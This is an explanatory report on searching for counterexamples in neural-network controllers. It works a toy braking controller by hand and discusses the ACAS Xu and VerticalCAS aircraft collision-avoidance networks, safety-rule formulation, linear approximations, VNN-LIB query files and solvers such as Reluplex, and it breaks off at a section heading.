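# Counterexample search for neural-network controllers: finding, mapping and repairing unsafe decisions

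## What a counterexample to a learned controller is

A controller, or policy, is a function that takes the current state of a machine and returns its next action. In a car, the state might be the gap to an obstacle and the speed at which that gap is closing, and the action might be to brake. Engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers because training can produce a good controller for tasks where writing one by hand is very hard. But nobody can confirm that a trained network is correct by reading it, and it may return good actions in nearly every state and disastrous ones in a few.

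Counterexample search looks for the few states in which a controller makes an unsafe decision. It is part of formal verification, which checks systems mathematically against written rules. Typically a person writes a safety rule as a formula, negates it, and gives the negation to a solver along with a description of the network. The solver then looks for an input on which the network breaks the rule.

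### From a state to an action

Most of these networks are small and simple. The input is the state, given as a short list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces negative results with zero. In matrix notation, a layer turns x into ReLU(Wx + b), where the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is applied to each entry. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs either a number that the machine uses directly, such as an acceleration, or a score for each available action, in which case the controller takes the action with the best score.

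A toy braking controller with two ReLUs shows the whole calculation, and is small enough to carry every later step by hand. A car approaches an obstacle. The gap p lies between 0 and 30 metres and the closing speed v between 0 and 10 metres per second. Once a second the controller computes

score = ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(p − 10)

and brakes at 5 m/s² for the next second if the score is above 0. Otherwise it keeps its speed. The first term grows with speed and favours braking; the second grows with the available room and counts against it.

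At v = 10 and p = 15, the score is 8 − 5 = 3, so the car brakes. At v = 10 and p = 25, the score is 8 − 15 = −7, so the car keeps its speed.

Both ReLUs are on (their inputs are positive) in these two states, so the score is v − p + 8. If the gap drops below 10 metres, the second ReLU switches off, and the score becomes v − 2 for any speed above 2. The activation pattern is the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. A ReLU network of any size is linear for a fixed pattern, which is why solvers can analyse it.

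### Two aircraft systems

Two controllers from aviation recur in the research. Both derive from ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed the one that large commercial aircraft carry today. The designers of ACAS X model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. They use dynamic programming to score every action in every state by the total reward expected after taking it. They store these scores in a table, and the pilot receives the advisory with the highest score.

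The score table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, is too large for avionics computers. ACAS Xu gives horizontal advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Seven variables describe its state. The table used in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) had 120 million grid points with five scores at each, and it took up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180. The latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores and replace the table.

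Researchers usually test solvers on the version in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Two of the seven variables, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. In these networks the *lowest* score marks the best action, whereas most other work uses the highest.

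VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend. It is an open-source stand-in for an early form of ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, and nobody intends to fly it. It has nine possible advisories:

- clear of conflict
- do not climb, and do not descend
- descend, or climb, at 1,500 feet per minute or more
- strengthen the descent, or the climb, to at least 1,500 feet per minute
- strengthen the descent, or the climb, to at least 2,500 feet per minute

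There are nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has nine outputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, shrank a table of 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes this way, and their networks gave the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder flies level, so their networks have three inputs. Other versions add the intruder's climb rate as a fourth, and layer sizes also differ between papers, so a result about "the VerticalCAS networks" holds only for the set tested.

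### Unsafe actions and losing states

The other 5.1% are compression errors, but they need not endanger anyone, because the network may have picked a different and equally safe manoeuvre. Agreement with the table guarantees a safe advisory only if the table itself is safe. A safety rule therefore has to refer to the failure to be avoided. For the toy car, that failure is a gap of zero, and for the aircraft it is a near mid-air collision, in which two planes come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

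A controller can't be required to avoid failure from every state, because failure is unavoidable from some of them. If the toy car is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second, the controller brakes (its score is 8 − 0 = 8), but the car still covers 7.5 metres in the next second and crashes. No other action would have prevented the crash. The states from which no sequence of actions avoids failure form the losing set, and every other state is recoverable.

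An action is unsafe if it makes failure unavoidable in a state where another action would have avoided it. This definition excludes states in which failure was already unavoidable. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) use almost the same definition for VerticalCAS in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They call an advisory "safeable" in a state if following it is safe now or if later advisories can still make it safe, and they look for states in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists.

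A counterexample is a concrete input on which the controller breaks the stated rule, or a start state together with the trajectory that leads from it to a violation. The failure set contains every input in the searched domain that is a counterexample.

Which inputs are counterexamples depends on the stated rule. Christensen and his co-authors require their system to return the table's advisory at every grid point, so even a harmless disagreement with the table counts as a failure.

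### Finding a failure and proving there is none

A solver searches for inputs that make a statement true, so its query is the negated safety rule: "the network picks an action that is unsafe here". If some input makes the query true, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable and the safety rule holds on the whole searched domain.

A single input is enough to show that a controller fails, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Proving that the controller never fails requires an argument that covers infinitely many inputs, because a network accepts every real number in its input ranges, not only those in its training data. Katz and colleagues raise this point about an earlier practice of testing ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If random encounters landed in some failure region once in a billion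 draws, the probability that all 1.5 million would miss it is about 99.85%.

A controller can be tested exhaustively on a grid of inputs. Christensen and colleagues check each of their vertical networks at all 4,053,465 grid points. This finds any counterexample at those points, but it doesn't cover the space between them, where sensor readings usually fall.

Two properties say how far to trust a verifier's answer. A sound verifier never declares that a rule holds when a counterexample exists. A complete one, given enough time, always settles the query one way or the other. Neither is worth much alone. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is perfectly sound, and one that answers "the rule holds" every time is complete in this sense and useless. With both properties in hand, a search that ends without a solution is a proof, and that is how Julian and colleagues read the result when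 Reluplex, the solver of Katz and his co-authors, finds no unsafeable advisory in a region. (Strictly, this holds for the algorithm on paper. The implementation rounds its numbers, and its developers say openly that they cannot guarantee soundness under rounding.)

The condition "given enough time" also matters, because solvers do run out of time. Many tools deliberately give up completeness to run faster. The 2026 round of an annual comparison of such tools therefore has three possible results: verified, falsified and unknown (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

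Some methods search for a violation but guarantee nothing if they find none. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification. Falsification finds bugs well, but when it finds none, the controller may be safe or the search may have missed a violation.

Average reward answers neither question, although it is the number that training usually improves and developers usually report. One reason is that a reward combines several goals. The rewards behind the aircraft tables penalise near-collisions, but also needless alerts and reversals of earlier advice, so a controller can offset a rare collision with many flights without alerts or collisions. Counting only the collisions has limits too. In the 2018 compression study, the final networks went through 10 million simulated encounters, and the estimated probability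 of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table they imitate. This slightly lower rate does not rule out an unsafe advisory somewhere, a limitation noted in the study. It also does not identify a state where the advisory is unsafe, and some of the near-collisions may have started in the losing set or come from the sensor noise in the simulation.

A controller's worst case can be far worse than its average performance. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The failures depended on possible but unlikely gusts, which ordinary test runs had hardly ever produced.

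### One decision or a whole run

An open-loop question is about a single decision, what the network outputs for a given input. For example, one rule that Katz and his co-authors checked on ACAS Xu is that the network should advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. A closed-loop question is about how the network and its environment act on each other over time. Each action changes the state, and the new state goes back into the network.

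Suppose the toy car starts at p = 25 and v = 10. The controller keeps its speed, and a second later the gap is 15 metres. The controller then brakes, and the car covers 7.5 metres while slowing to 5 metres per second. The score is now 3 − 0 = 3, so the controller brakes again and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. This run is safe, but it doesn't show whether runs from other start states are safe.

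The tool comparison of Sasaki and colleagues includes a closed-loop version of VerticalCAS. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it, and 25 seconds remain until the two lose horizontal separation. VerticalCAS issues a new advisory every second. The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten steps, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. A counterexample therefore has to include the pilot's accelerations as well as the start state.

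Open-loop rules are easier to check, but Julian and Kochenderfer call rules like the strong right turn "only sanity checks", because a network can satisfy them all and still steer into a collision over several steps. Closed-loop analysis checks for such multi-step failures directly, but usually only up to a time limit. Teuber and colleagues object that these limits tend to be only seconds long, whereas a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

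The losing set connects the two views. A run that begins in a recoverable state and ends in a crash must enter the losing set at some step, and the action at that step is unsafe by definition. This assumes that "recoverable" already allows for the worst the environment can do. A controller that never picks an unsafe action therefore never leaves the recoverable states. That condition can be checked one decision at a time, but the check requires knowing the losing set, or at least a safe approximation of it.

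The work begins with stating the rule and then searching for an input or a trajectory that breaks it. Any hit must be checked against the exact network and the exact motion of the machine, because many methods approximate one or the other and can report a spurious counterexample, a failure that does not occur in the exact problem. The next step is to map the failure set, since one bad point does not show whether the region around it is very small or a large part of the domain. Repair then changes the network so that its counterexamples disappear while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. The repaired network must be searched again, because changing a few weights can alter its choices in states far from the ones that prompted the repair.

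## Writing down which actions are unsafe

Before a solver can search for unsafe actions, someone has to define "unsafe" as a formula over the network's numerical inputs and outputs. The output part is usually easy. The toy controller keeps its speed exactly when its score is 0 or less, so "the network keeps its speed" becomes score ≤ 0. For an ACAS Xu network, "the network advises clear of conflict" becomes four comparisons, which require the clear-of-conflict score to be at or below each of the other four scores.

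The half about inputs has to identify the states in which that action is unsafe, and for a real machine this can be a research problem in itself. Engineers have derived these states from their own judgement, collision geometry, existing safety proofs and computed sets of safe states.

### Hand-written rules

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for ACAS Xu by asking what the advice should be in easily described situations. They wanted to avoid needless turns, inconsistent alerts inside a region that calls for one advisory, and strong alerts while the loss of vertical separation is still far off. Each rule combines input ranges with a condition on the scores.

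| Rule | Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same as rule 1 | Clear of conflict does not score worst | 36 | Holds on 1, fails on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, flying towards the aircraft | Anything but clear of conflict | 42 | Holds |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly | Anything but clear of conflict | 42 | Holds |
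| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Holds |

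Rule 3 covers every state in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, at an angle between −0.06 and 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either side of the nose), with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly the opposite direction). The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. In all these states, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. The query keeps the input ranges but reverses this last condition, so a solution is any state in those ranges where clear of conflict does have the lowest score.

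At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, too late for a turn to help much. Rule 3 therefore tests whether the network raises an alert in an obvious emergency, not whether the alert would prevent a collision. The rule does not cover an intruder 1,900 feet away.

Rule 2 has a different weakness in that it is stricter than necessary. It covers intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these cases, clear of conflict must not have the highest score, which in these networks would make it the worst choice. Katz and his co-authors applied the rule to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict, and found violations in 35 of them. They concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have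 a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. The violation of rule 8, however, was a real error. The network's output did not match the score table, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain it.

A local robustness rule can be written without any knowledge of aircraft. It requires the network to give the same advisory for every input that differs from a chosen input by at most δ in each coordinate. At one of five test points, the solver found a change of advisory for δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none for δ = 0.025. Because the rule doesn't test whether the advisory is correct, a network can satisfy it by giving the wrong advisory throughout the neighbourhood, or break it by switching advisories exactly where it should.

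### States where the next action decides

A rule can also start from the collision itself. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, study a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at equal and constant horizontal speed. At each step both choose a vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to intercept, and the other aircraft tries to escape with as little change of altitude as possible. Its limit is 0.2 pixels per second squared, against 0.15 for the intruder, so it can outmanoeuvre the intruder if it starts early enough. The team sorts the states of this game into four groups:

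- **safeable:** whatever the controller does now, it can still avoid the intruder on the next step
- **critical:** it can still avoid the intruder on the next step, but only if it picks a suitable action now
- **unsafe:** whatever it does now, it cannot be sure of avoiding the intruder on the next step
- **fail:** the collision is unavoidable or already happening

Here "safeable" and "unsafe" describe states, although Julian and colleagues use "safeable" for advisories and this report elsewhere uses "unsafe" for actions. An action can be unsafe only in a critical state, so the search can skip all other states.

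For the toy car, the critical states follow from school physics. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. If stopping at a gap of exactly zero counts as no collision, a state is recoverable when

p ≥ v²/10.

If the car keeps its speed for one second, it uses up v metres of the gap and still needs v²/10 metres to stop. Keeping speed therefore leads out of the recoverable states when p is less than v + v²/10. Together, the two conditions say when keeping speed is unsafe:

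v²/10 ≤ p < v + v²/10.

At 10 metres per second, this covers gaps of at least 10 metres but less than 20. Below 10 metres a crash is unavoidable, and from 20 metres the car can wait another second and still stop in time. Braking is never unsafe, because if the car can still stop in time, it can do so by braking now. The complete query for the toy controller combines the two inequalities with score ≤ 0.

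In the aircraft game, critical states are rare. Genin and colleagues divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict into 23.2 million cubes, of which only 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios reached a critical cube, so the rest could not have revealed an unsafe action. The solver searched the critical cubes directly and could rule out unsafe actions in only a minority of them.

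### Envelopes with a proof behind them

Deriving the critical states gets much harder when the motion is more complicated than that of a car on a line. But for some machines, control theorists have already proved that a strategy is safe. They often state the strategy as a control envelope, which gives the permitted actions in each state. A network can then learn to choose among these actions for comfort or economy.

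Teuber and colleagues developed a method called VerSAILLE that turns such a proof into a rule for a network. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, and it supplies two formulas. The invariant is a condition that holds in every permitted start state and still holds after each round of decision and motion, so the system never leaves it while the controller obeys the envelope. The controller condition states which actions the envelope permits in a given state, and a technique called ModelPlex derives it automatically. The query is then

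invariant and not controller condition.

A solution is a state inside the invariant in which the network takes an action that the envelope forbids. If a sound verifier finds no solution, the network takes only actions that the safety proof covers, so the proof also applies to the network, with no time limit.

The running example in their paper is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, at strength B. It permits zero acceleration if

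2B(p + T·v_rel) > v_rel²,

where T is the longest time between two decisions and v_rel is the relative velocity, which is negative while the gap is closing. With B = 5, T = 1 and v = −v_rel, this becomes p > v + v²/10. The invariant becomes p ≥ v²/10, with p above zero. These are the toy car's conditions except at the boundary, because Teuber and his co-authors count a gap of zero as a crash and therefore need the strict sign.

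The guarantee covers only what the envelope and the query cover. For VerticalCAS, the team took its envelope and invariant from earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance, and restricted the search to intruders in level flight and to 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. Like that earlier work, it left out clear-of-conflict advisories. A "safe" verdict therefore means that the network's alerts never lead to a collision from within the invariant, but it does not cover cases where the network fails to raise an alert when it should.

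These queries are also much larger than those in the toy example. The VerticalCAS formulas contain up to 112 different comparisons, nested up to nine levels deep. Standard solvers need a flat list of conditions, and expanding the formulas directly could produce up to 39 trillion separate queries. Teuber and colleagues group the output conditions by input region, which reduces this to about 19,000.

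An envelope must also specify how other cars may behave. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same approach to a neural highway controller, with a second car in front. In simulation, the controller caused 538 crashes when the front car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows traffic. When the front car could make emergency stops, there were more than 3,000 crashes. Cars following the driver model rarely brake that hard, so training had included few emergency stops and the controller had not learned to allow for them. An envelope that assumes ordinary drivers would have excluded the additional crashes from the search.

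### Sets that a controller can stay inside

Where nobody has proved an envelope, an algorithm may be able to compute a controlled invariant set from the equations of motion. From every state in such a set, at least one action keeps the next state in the set under any permitted disturbance. In the toy example, the states with p ≥ v²/10 form such a set because braking never leads out of it. The safety rule is then that whenever the machine is in the set, the network's action must keep it there.

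Testers can also use such a set to tell whether a controller is to blame for a failure. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes tests of cruise and lane-keeping controllers in which the car starts on the boundary of a controlled invariant set. Some controller could have kept the car safe from each of these start states, so the controller under test is at fault if it fails. Starts on the boundary were good at exposing failures in the first moments of a run, while carefully chosen disturbances exposed failures that build up over time.

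Which actions the rule flags depends heavily on the choice of disturbances. For a lane-keeping car, the curvature of the road is a disturbance that carries the car away from the centre of the lane. If the set has to allow for every possible bend at every moment, it becomes small, and the rule flags steering that would be dangerous only on a road that twists without warning. A real car gets some information about the next bend from its cameras and maps.

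*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) contains a simulation of this difference. With the next five disturbances known in advance, the computed safe set included start states outside the largest set possible without preview. From one such state, a supervisor using the larger set kept the car in its lane, while one using the smaller set let the car leave it at the second step.

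A lane-keeping study used preview in its search for counterexamples. Its neural controllers receive a reference path for the car to follow, and its safety rule treats this path as a known disturbance, so an action's safety is assessed for the road ahead rather than for every conceivable road. Using a neural network verifier, the researchers found counterexamples for all three controllers within minutes, even where normal performance matched that of the baseline, a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and replans at each step. They report that preview reduced false alarms.

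### Replacing a curve with a line

These rules tend to contain squares, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Many solvers, however, accept only linear constraints. A linear rule keeps the whole problem linear for each activation pattern, so the solver can check each pattern quickly, but a v² term makes the problem nonlinear.

The usual remedy is to replace the curve with straight lines. For the toy car, we consider speeds from 8 to 10 metres per second and gaps from 10 to 30 metres. Leaving out gaps below 10 metres excludes no failures, because the controller always brakes there at these speeds. The condition p ≥ v²/10 also holds throughout this range, since v²/10 is at most 10, so only the upper boundary, v + v²/10, still has to be replaced with a line.

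The tangent to this curve at v = 10 is 3v − 10. The curve bends upwards, so the tangent lies below it everywhere else, and any state with p < 3v − 10 also satisfies the exact condition. Every solution to the tangent query is therefore a real failure, but the query misses some failures. For example, at v = 9 and p = 17 the score is 7 − 7 = 0, and the car keeps its speed. One second later it has 8 metres left and needs 8.1 to stop, so it crashes. The query misses this state because the tangent at v = 9 is 3 × 9 − 10 = 17, and p is not below 17.

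The chord, the straight line that joins the ends of the curve at v = 8 and v = 10, is p = 2.8v − 8. It lies above the curve between its ends, so the query with p < 2.8v − 8 misses no failure in this range, but it can also report safe states as failures. For example, at v = 8.9 and p = 16.9 the score is 0 again and the chord is at 16.92, so this state satisfies the query. One second later the car has 8 metres left and needs only 7.921 metres to stop, so it stops about 8 centimetres short of the obstacle.

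The controller fails if the tangent query has a solution, and it is safe in this range if the chord query has none. If only the chord query has a solution, the result is inconclusive, and someone has to test the solution against the exact rule or use shorter lines. The chord is at most 0.1 metres above the curve. Splitting it into two chords, from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10, reduces the largest error to 0.025 metres but gives the solver two cases to examine.

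Larger studies use the same idea with more pieces. Teuber and colleagues bound each curve in their queries from both sides with piecewise linear functions. Genin and colleagues use an even simpler approximation. On each square of a grid, they replace the curved limit on acceleration with a constant, chosen so that no dangerous state is missed.

### Rules that are too strict or too loose

A written rule can differ from the intended one for reasons unrelated to lines. Suppose an engineer cautiously assumes that the toy car brakes at only 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance becomes v²/5, and the rule flags keeping speed whenever p is at least v²/5 but below v + v²/5. At v = 8 and p = 17, the rule flags the controller's decision to keep its speed because 17 is below 20.8. But the real car has 9 metres left after that second and can stop in 6.4, so the decision is safe.

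A rule that is too strict in this way produces false alarms, like the 35 networks that failed rule 2. These take time to inspect, and a repair that removes them changes good behaviour. But if the rule includes every truly unsafe action and a solver proves that it has no counterexample, the network is still proven safe, so verification work usually uses the stricter rule when in doubt.

Now suppose the engineer assumes the brakes can slow the car at 10 m/s². The stopping distance shrinks to v²/20, and keeping speed counts as unsafe only when the gap is below v + v²/20, which is at most 15 metres for speeds up to 10 metres per second. Between 8 and 10 metres per second, the controller keeps its speed only when the gap is at least v + 8, which is at least 16 metres, so the query has no solution. The solver correctly proves that the rule holds under this assumption, but the car at v = 9 and p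 = 17 still crashes.

A rule that is too loose can give this false assurance. Its counterexamples are genuine as long as it flags only unsafe actions, but finding no counterexample proves little about the machine. Searching too narrow a domain has the same effect. The toy search covers only speeds between 8 and 10 metres per second, but the toy controller never brakes at 2 metres per second or less. At 2 metres per second, the machine would roll into an obstacle 1 metre away, although braking would stop it within 40 centimetres.

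A single rule can be too strict in some states and too loose in others. Hand-written rules are especially prone to this because they aren't derived from the conditions that lead to a collision. An envelope or a controlled invariant set usually errs only by being too strict, if its model of the machine is right. The set may not be the largest possible, so the machine may still be able to avoid a crash after leaving it.

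### The file that goes to the solver

Most tools read the network from a file in ONNX, a general exchange format, and the query from a second file in a language called VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls VNN-LIB the de facto standard and says it is limited to linear arithmetic over real numbers, which is another reason to replace curves with straight lines.

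A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, not the safety rule. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the annual competition for neural-network verification tools uses this convention for every file.

Here is the chord query for the toy car in version 2.0 of the language, without the opening line that gives the version number. X[0] is the gap, X[1] is the closing speed and Y[0] is the score.

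```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

; searched domain
(assert (>= X[0] 10.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 30.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 8.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 10.0))

; keeping speed is unsafe in this state (chord)
(assert (< X[0] (- (* 2.8 X[1]) 8.0)))

; the network keeps its speed
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

All the assertions must hold at once. If the author wrote the desired behaviour, Y[0] > 0, in the last line, the solver would return states in which the car correctly brakes, and a careless reader would mistake them for failures.

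Some rules need "or" as well as "and". ACAS Xu rule 5 demands a strong right turn, so the network breaks it if any one of the other four advisories scores lower, and the query lists these four alternatives. Rule 3 needs only "and", because the network breaks it only if clear of conflict scores lower than all the others.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so solvers accept incompatible variants of it. Version 1.0 also assumes a single network with one input and one output, so users cannot directly write a property that compares the network's outputs for two different inputs, such as "if the car brakes at some speed, it also brakes at any higher speed with the same gap". Version 2.0 allows this by letting users declare the same network twice. Its grammar also allows the product of two variables, so users can write v²,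 though a solver for linear constraints still cannot use it.

The word "real" in the toy file specifies exact arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, but many solvers treat the numbers as exact. Version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which arithmetic they meant. In version 2.0, Roy and colleagues treat "real" as explicit permission to ignore rounding, so whoever writes the query accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the network that runs in the car.

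## How a solver finds a failing input

A solver reads the network file and the query file and merges them into one list of constraints. Every number that the network computes between input and output becomes a variable. For the toy car, the variables are the gap p, the closing speed v, the inputs a and b of the two ReLUs, their outputs c and d, and the score s:

- a = v − 2 and b = p − 10
- c = ReLU(a) and d = ReLU(b)
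- s = c − d

The query adds the ranges of p and v, the condition under which keeping speed is unsafe (v²/10 ≤ p < v + v²/10), and the condition that the network keeps its speed (s ≤ 0). A solution gives each variable a value so that all the constraints hold, and its values of p and v are the counterexample. The network computes the other five values from these two, so anyone can reproduce them by running the network.

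If straight lines replace the squared terms, only the two ReLU equations in this list are nonlinear. Solvers differ mainly in how they handle those two equations.

### Four cases for the toy car

The toy controller has two ReLUs, each either on or off, so it has four activation patterns. Within each pattern the score is a linear formula, so the query can be solved with school algebra. In the table, the speed unit is ReLU(v − 2) and the gap unit is ReLU(p − 10).

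| Speed unit | Gap unit | States | Score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | v > 2, p > 10 | v − p + 8 | At speeds above √80 |
| Off | Off | v ≤ 2, p ≤ 10 | 0 | At every speed above 0 |
| On | Off | v > 2, p ≤ 10 | v − 2 | None |
| Off | On | v ≤ 2, p > 10 | 10 − p | None |

With both units on, the car keeps its speed when p is at least v + 8, which is unsafe when p is less than v + v²/10. A gap can satisfy both conditions only if v²/10 is more than 8, so v must exceed √80, about 8.94 metres per second. For example, at v = 10 and p = 18, the score is 8 − 8 = 0, so the car keeps its speed. One second later it has 8 metres left but needs 10 metres to stop.

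When both units are off, the score is 0 and the car does not brake, which explains the crash at v = 2 and p = 1 in the previous section.

The remaining patterns contain no failures. When the speed is above 2 metres per second and the gap is 10 metres or less, the score is positive and the car brakes. When the speed is 2 metres per second or less and the gap is more than 10 metres, the car keeps its speed, which is safe because at such speeds it needs to brake only if the gap is below 2.4 metres.

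Using the straight lines from the previous section changes these answers slightly. With the tangent rule, p < 3v − 10, the case with both units on has solutions only for v above 9, so the query misses the failures between 8.94 and 9. With the chord rule, p < 2.8v − 8, the solutions start at about 8.89, and those below 8.94 are false alarms. The tangent rule also misses every low-speed failure, because 3v − 10 is negative when v is 2 or less. Searching at those speeds requires a tangent drawn there.

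### Simplex with as few splits as possible

Solving every pattern separately is infeasible for a larger network. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid most of this work. They started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints.

Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps the linear equations true. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the algorithm changes another variable to bring it back. If no other variable can change in the direction needed without leaving its own range, the constraints have no solution. Once every value is within its range, the values are a solution.

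Reluplex adds the ReLUs but lets the search violate them temporarily. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and repairs any mismatch later. Here is a simplified run on the toy car with the tangent rule. It leaves out the condition p ≥ v²/10, which the final state also meets.

1. The inputs v and p and the ReLU outputs c and d start at 0. The rule p < 3v − 10 fails because 0 is not below −10, so the solver raises v to 10.
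2. The speed unit now has input 8 and output 0. The solver raises its output c to 8.
3. The score is now 8 − 0 = 8, but the query requires 0 or less. The solver raises d to 8.
4. The gap unit now has output 8 and input −10. The solver raises its input to 8, which makes p = 18.
5. All constraints hold, since 18 is below 3 × 10 − 10 = 20. The counterexample is v = 10 and p = 18.

In this run, Reluplex never had to fix a ReLU as on or off in advance. But one repair often undoes another, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem in two when a count reaches 5, a threshold the team chose by experiment. In one branch the ReLU is on and its output equals its input, and in the other it is off and its output is 0. The ReLU is therefore linear within each branch.

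Bounds on a ReLU's input can make splitting it unnecessary. If v lies between 8 and 10 and p between 10 and 30, the speed unit's input lies between 6 and 8 and the gap unit's input lies between 0 and 20. Neither input can be negative, so the solver can replace both ReLUs with linear equations before it starts. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often narrowed the bounds enough that all the others needed no splitting.

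The solver also saves work by tracing contradictions to their cause. If it has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth caused a contradiction, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth together, without trying their other branches.

Marabou, a successor that Katz and others released in 2019, also combines a simplex core with splitting on demand.

### Integer variables and general SMT solvers

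Mixed-integer programming is another way to express the choice between on and off. It adds a variable z to each ReLU that can only be 0 or 1. On the full range of speeds, the input of the speed unit lies between −2 and 8, and these four constraints replace its equation:

- c ≥ 0
- c ≥ v − 2
- c ≤ 8z
- c ≤ v − 2z

If z is 1, the constraints force c to equal v − 2. If z is 0, they force c to be 0 and v to be at most 2. The numbers 8 and 2 come from the bounds on the unit's input, so a solver needs such bounds for every ReLU before it can write the constraints.

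The solver first allows z to be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear, and later tries z = 0 and z = 1 separately. The fractions introduce slack. At v = 2 the speed unit outputs 0, but with z = 0.2 the constraints allow c to be as high as 1.6. Narrower bounds reduce this slack, and a ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no z.

General SMT solvers accept formulas from many fields, written with "and", "or" and "not". In such a formula, a ReLU becomes the statement "either the input is at least 0 and the output equals it, or the input is at most 0 and the output is 0". One part of the solver picks a side of each "or", and another checks whether the resulting constraints can all hold at once. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, also accepts products of variables, so it can work on the exact toy query with v².

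dReal is designed for formulas with smooth functions such as sine or the exponential, which occur in the motion of many machines and in networks that do not use ReLUs. No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly, so dReal works with a tolerance δ that the user sets. If it returns "unsat", the formula has no solution. If it returns "δ-sat", the formula has a solution once every constraint is loosened by at most δ, and the original may have none.

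With δ = 0.001, for example, the solver could return v = 8.944 and p = 16.944 for the toy query. The score there is 0 and the car keeps its speed. A second later it has 8 metres left and needs 7.9995 to stop, so it stops half a millimetre short of the obstacle.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. All eight queries had solutions, and each solver had four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, the three it solved needed no case splits and the other five did. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

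According to the team, the SMT solvers did poorly because they had no direct support for ReLUs and calculated with exact fractions, which is usually at least ten times slower than ordinary rounded arithmetic.

### Reluplex on the aircraft networks

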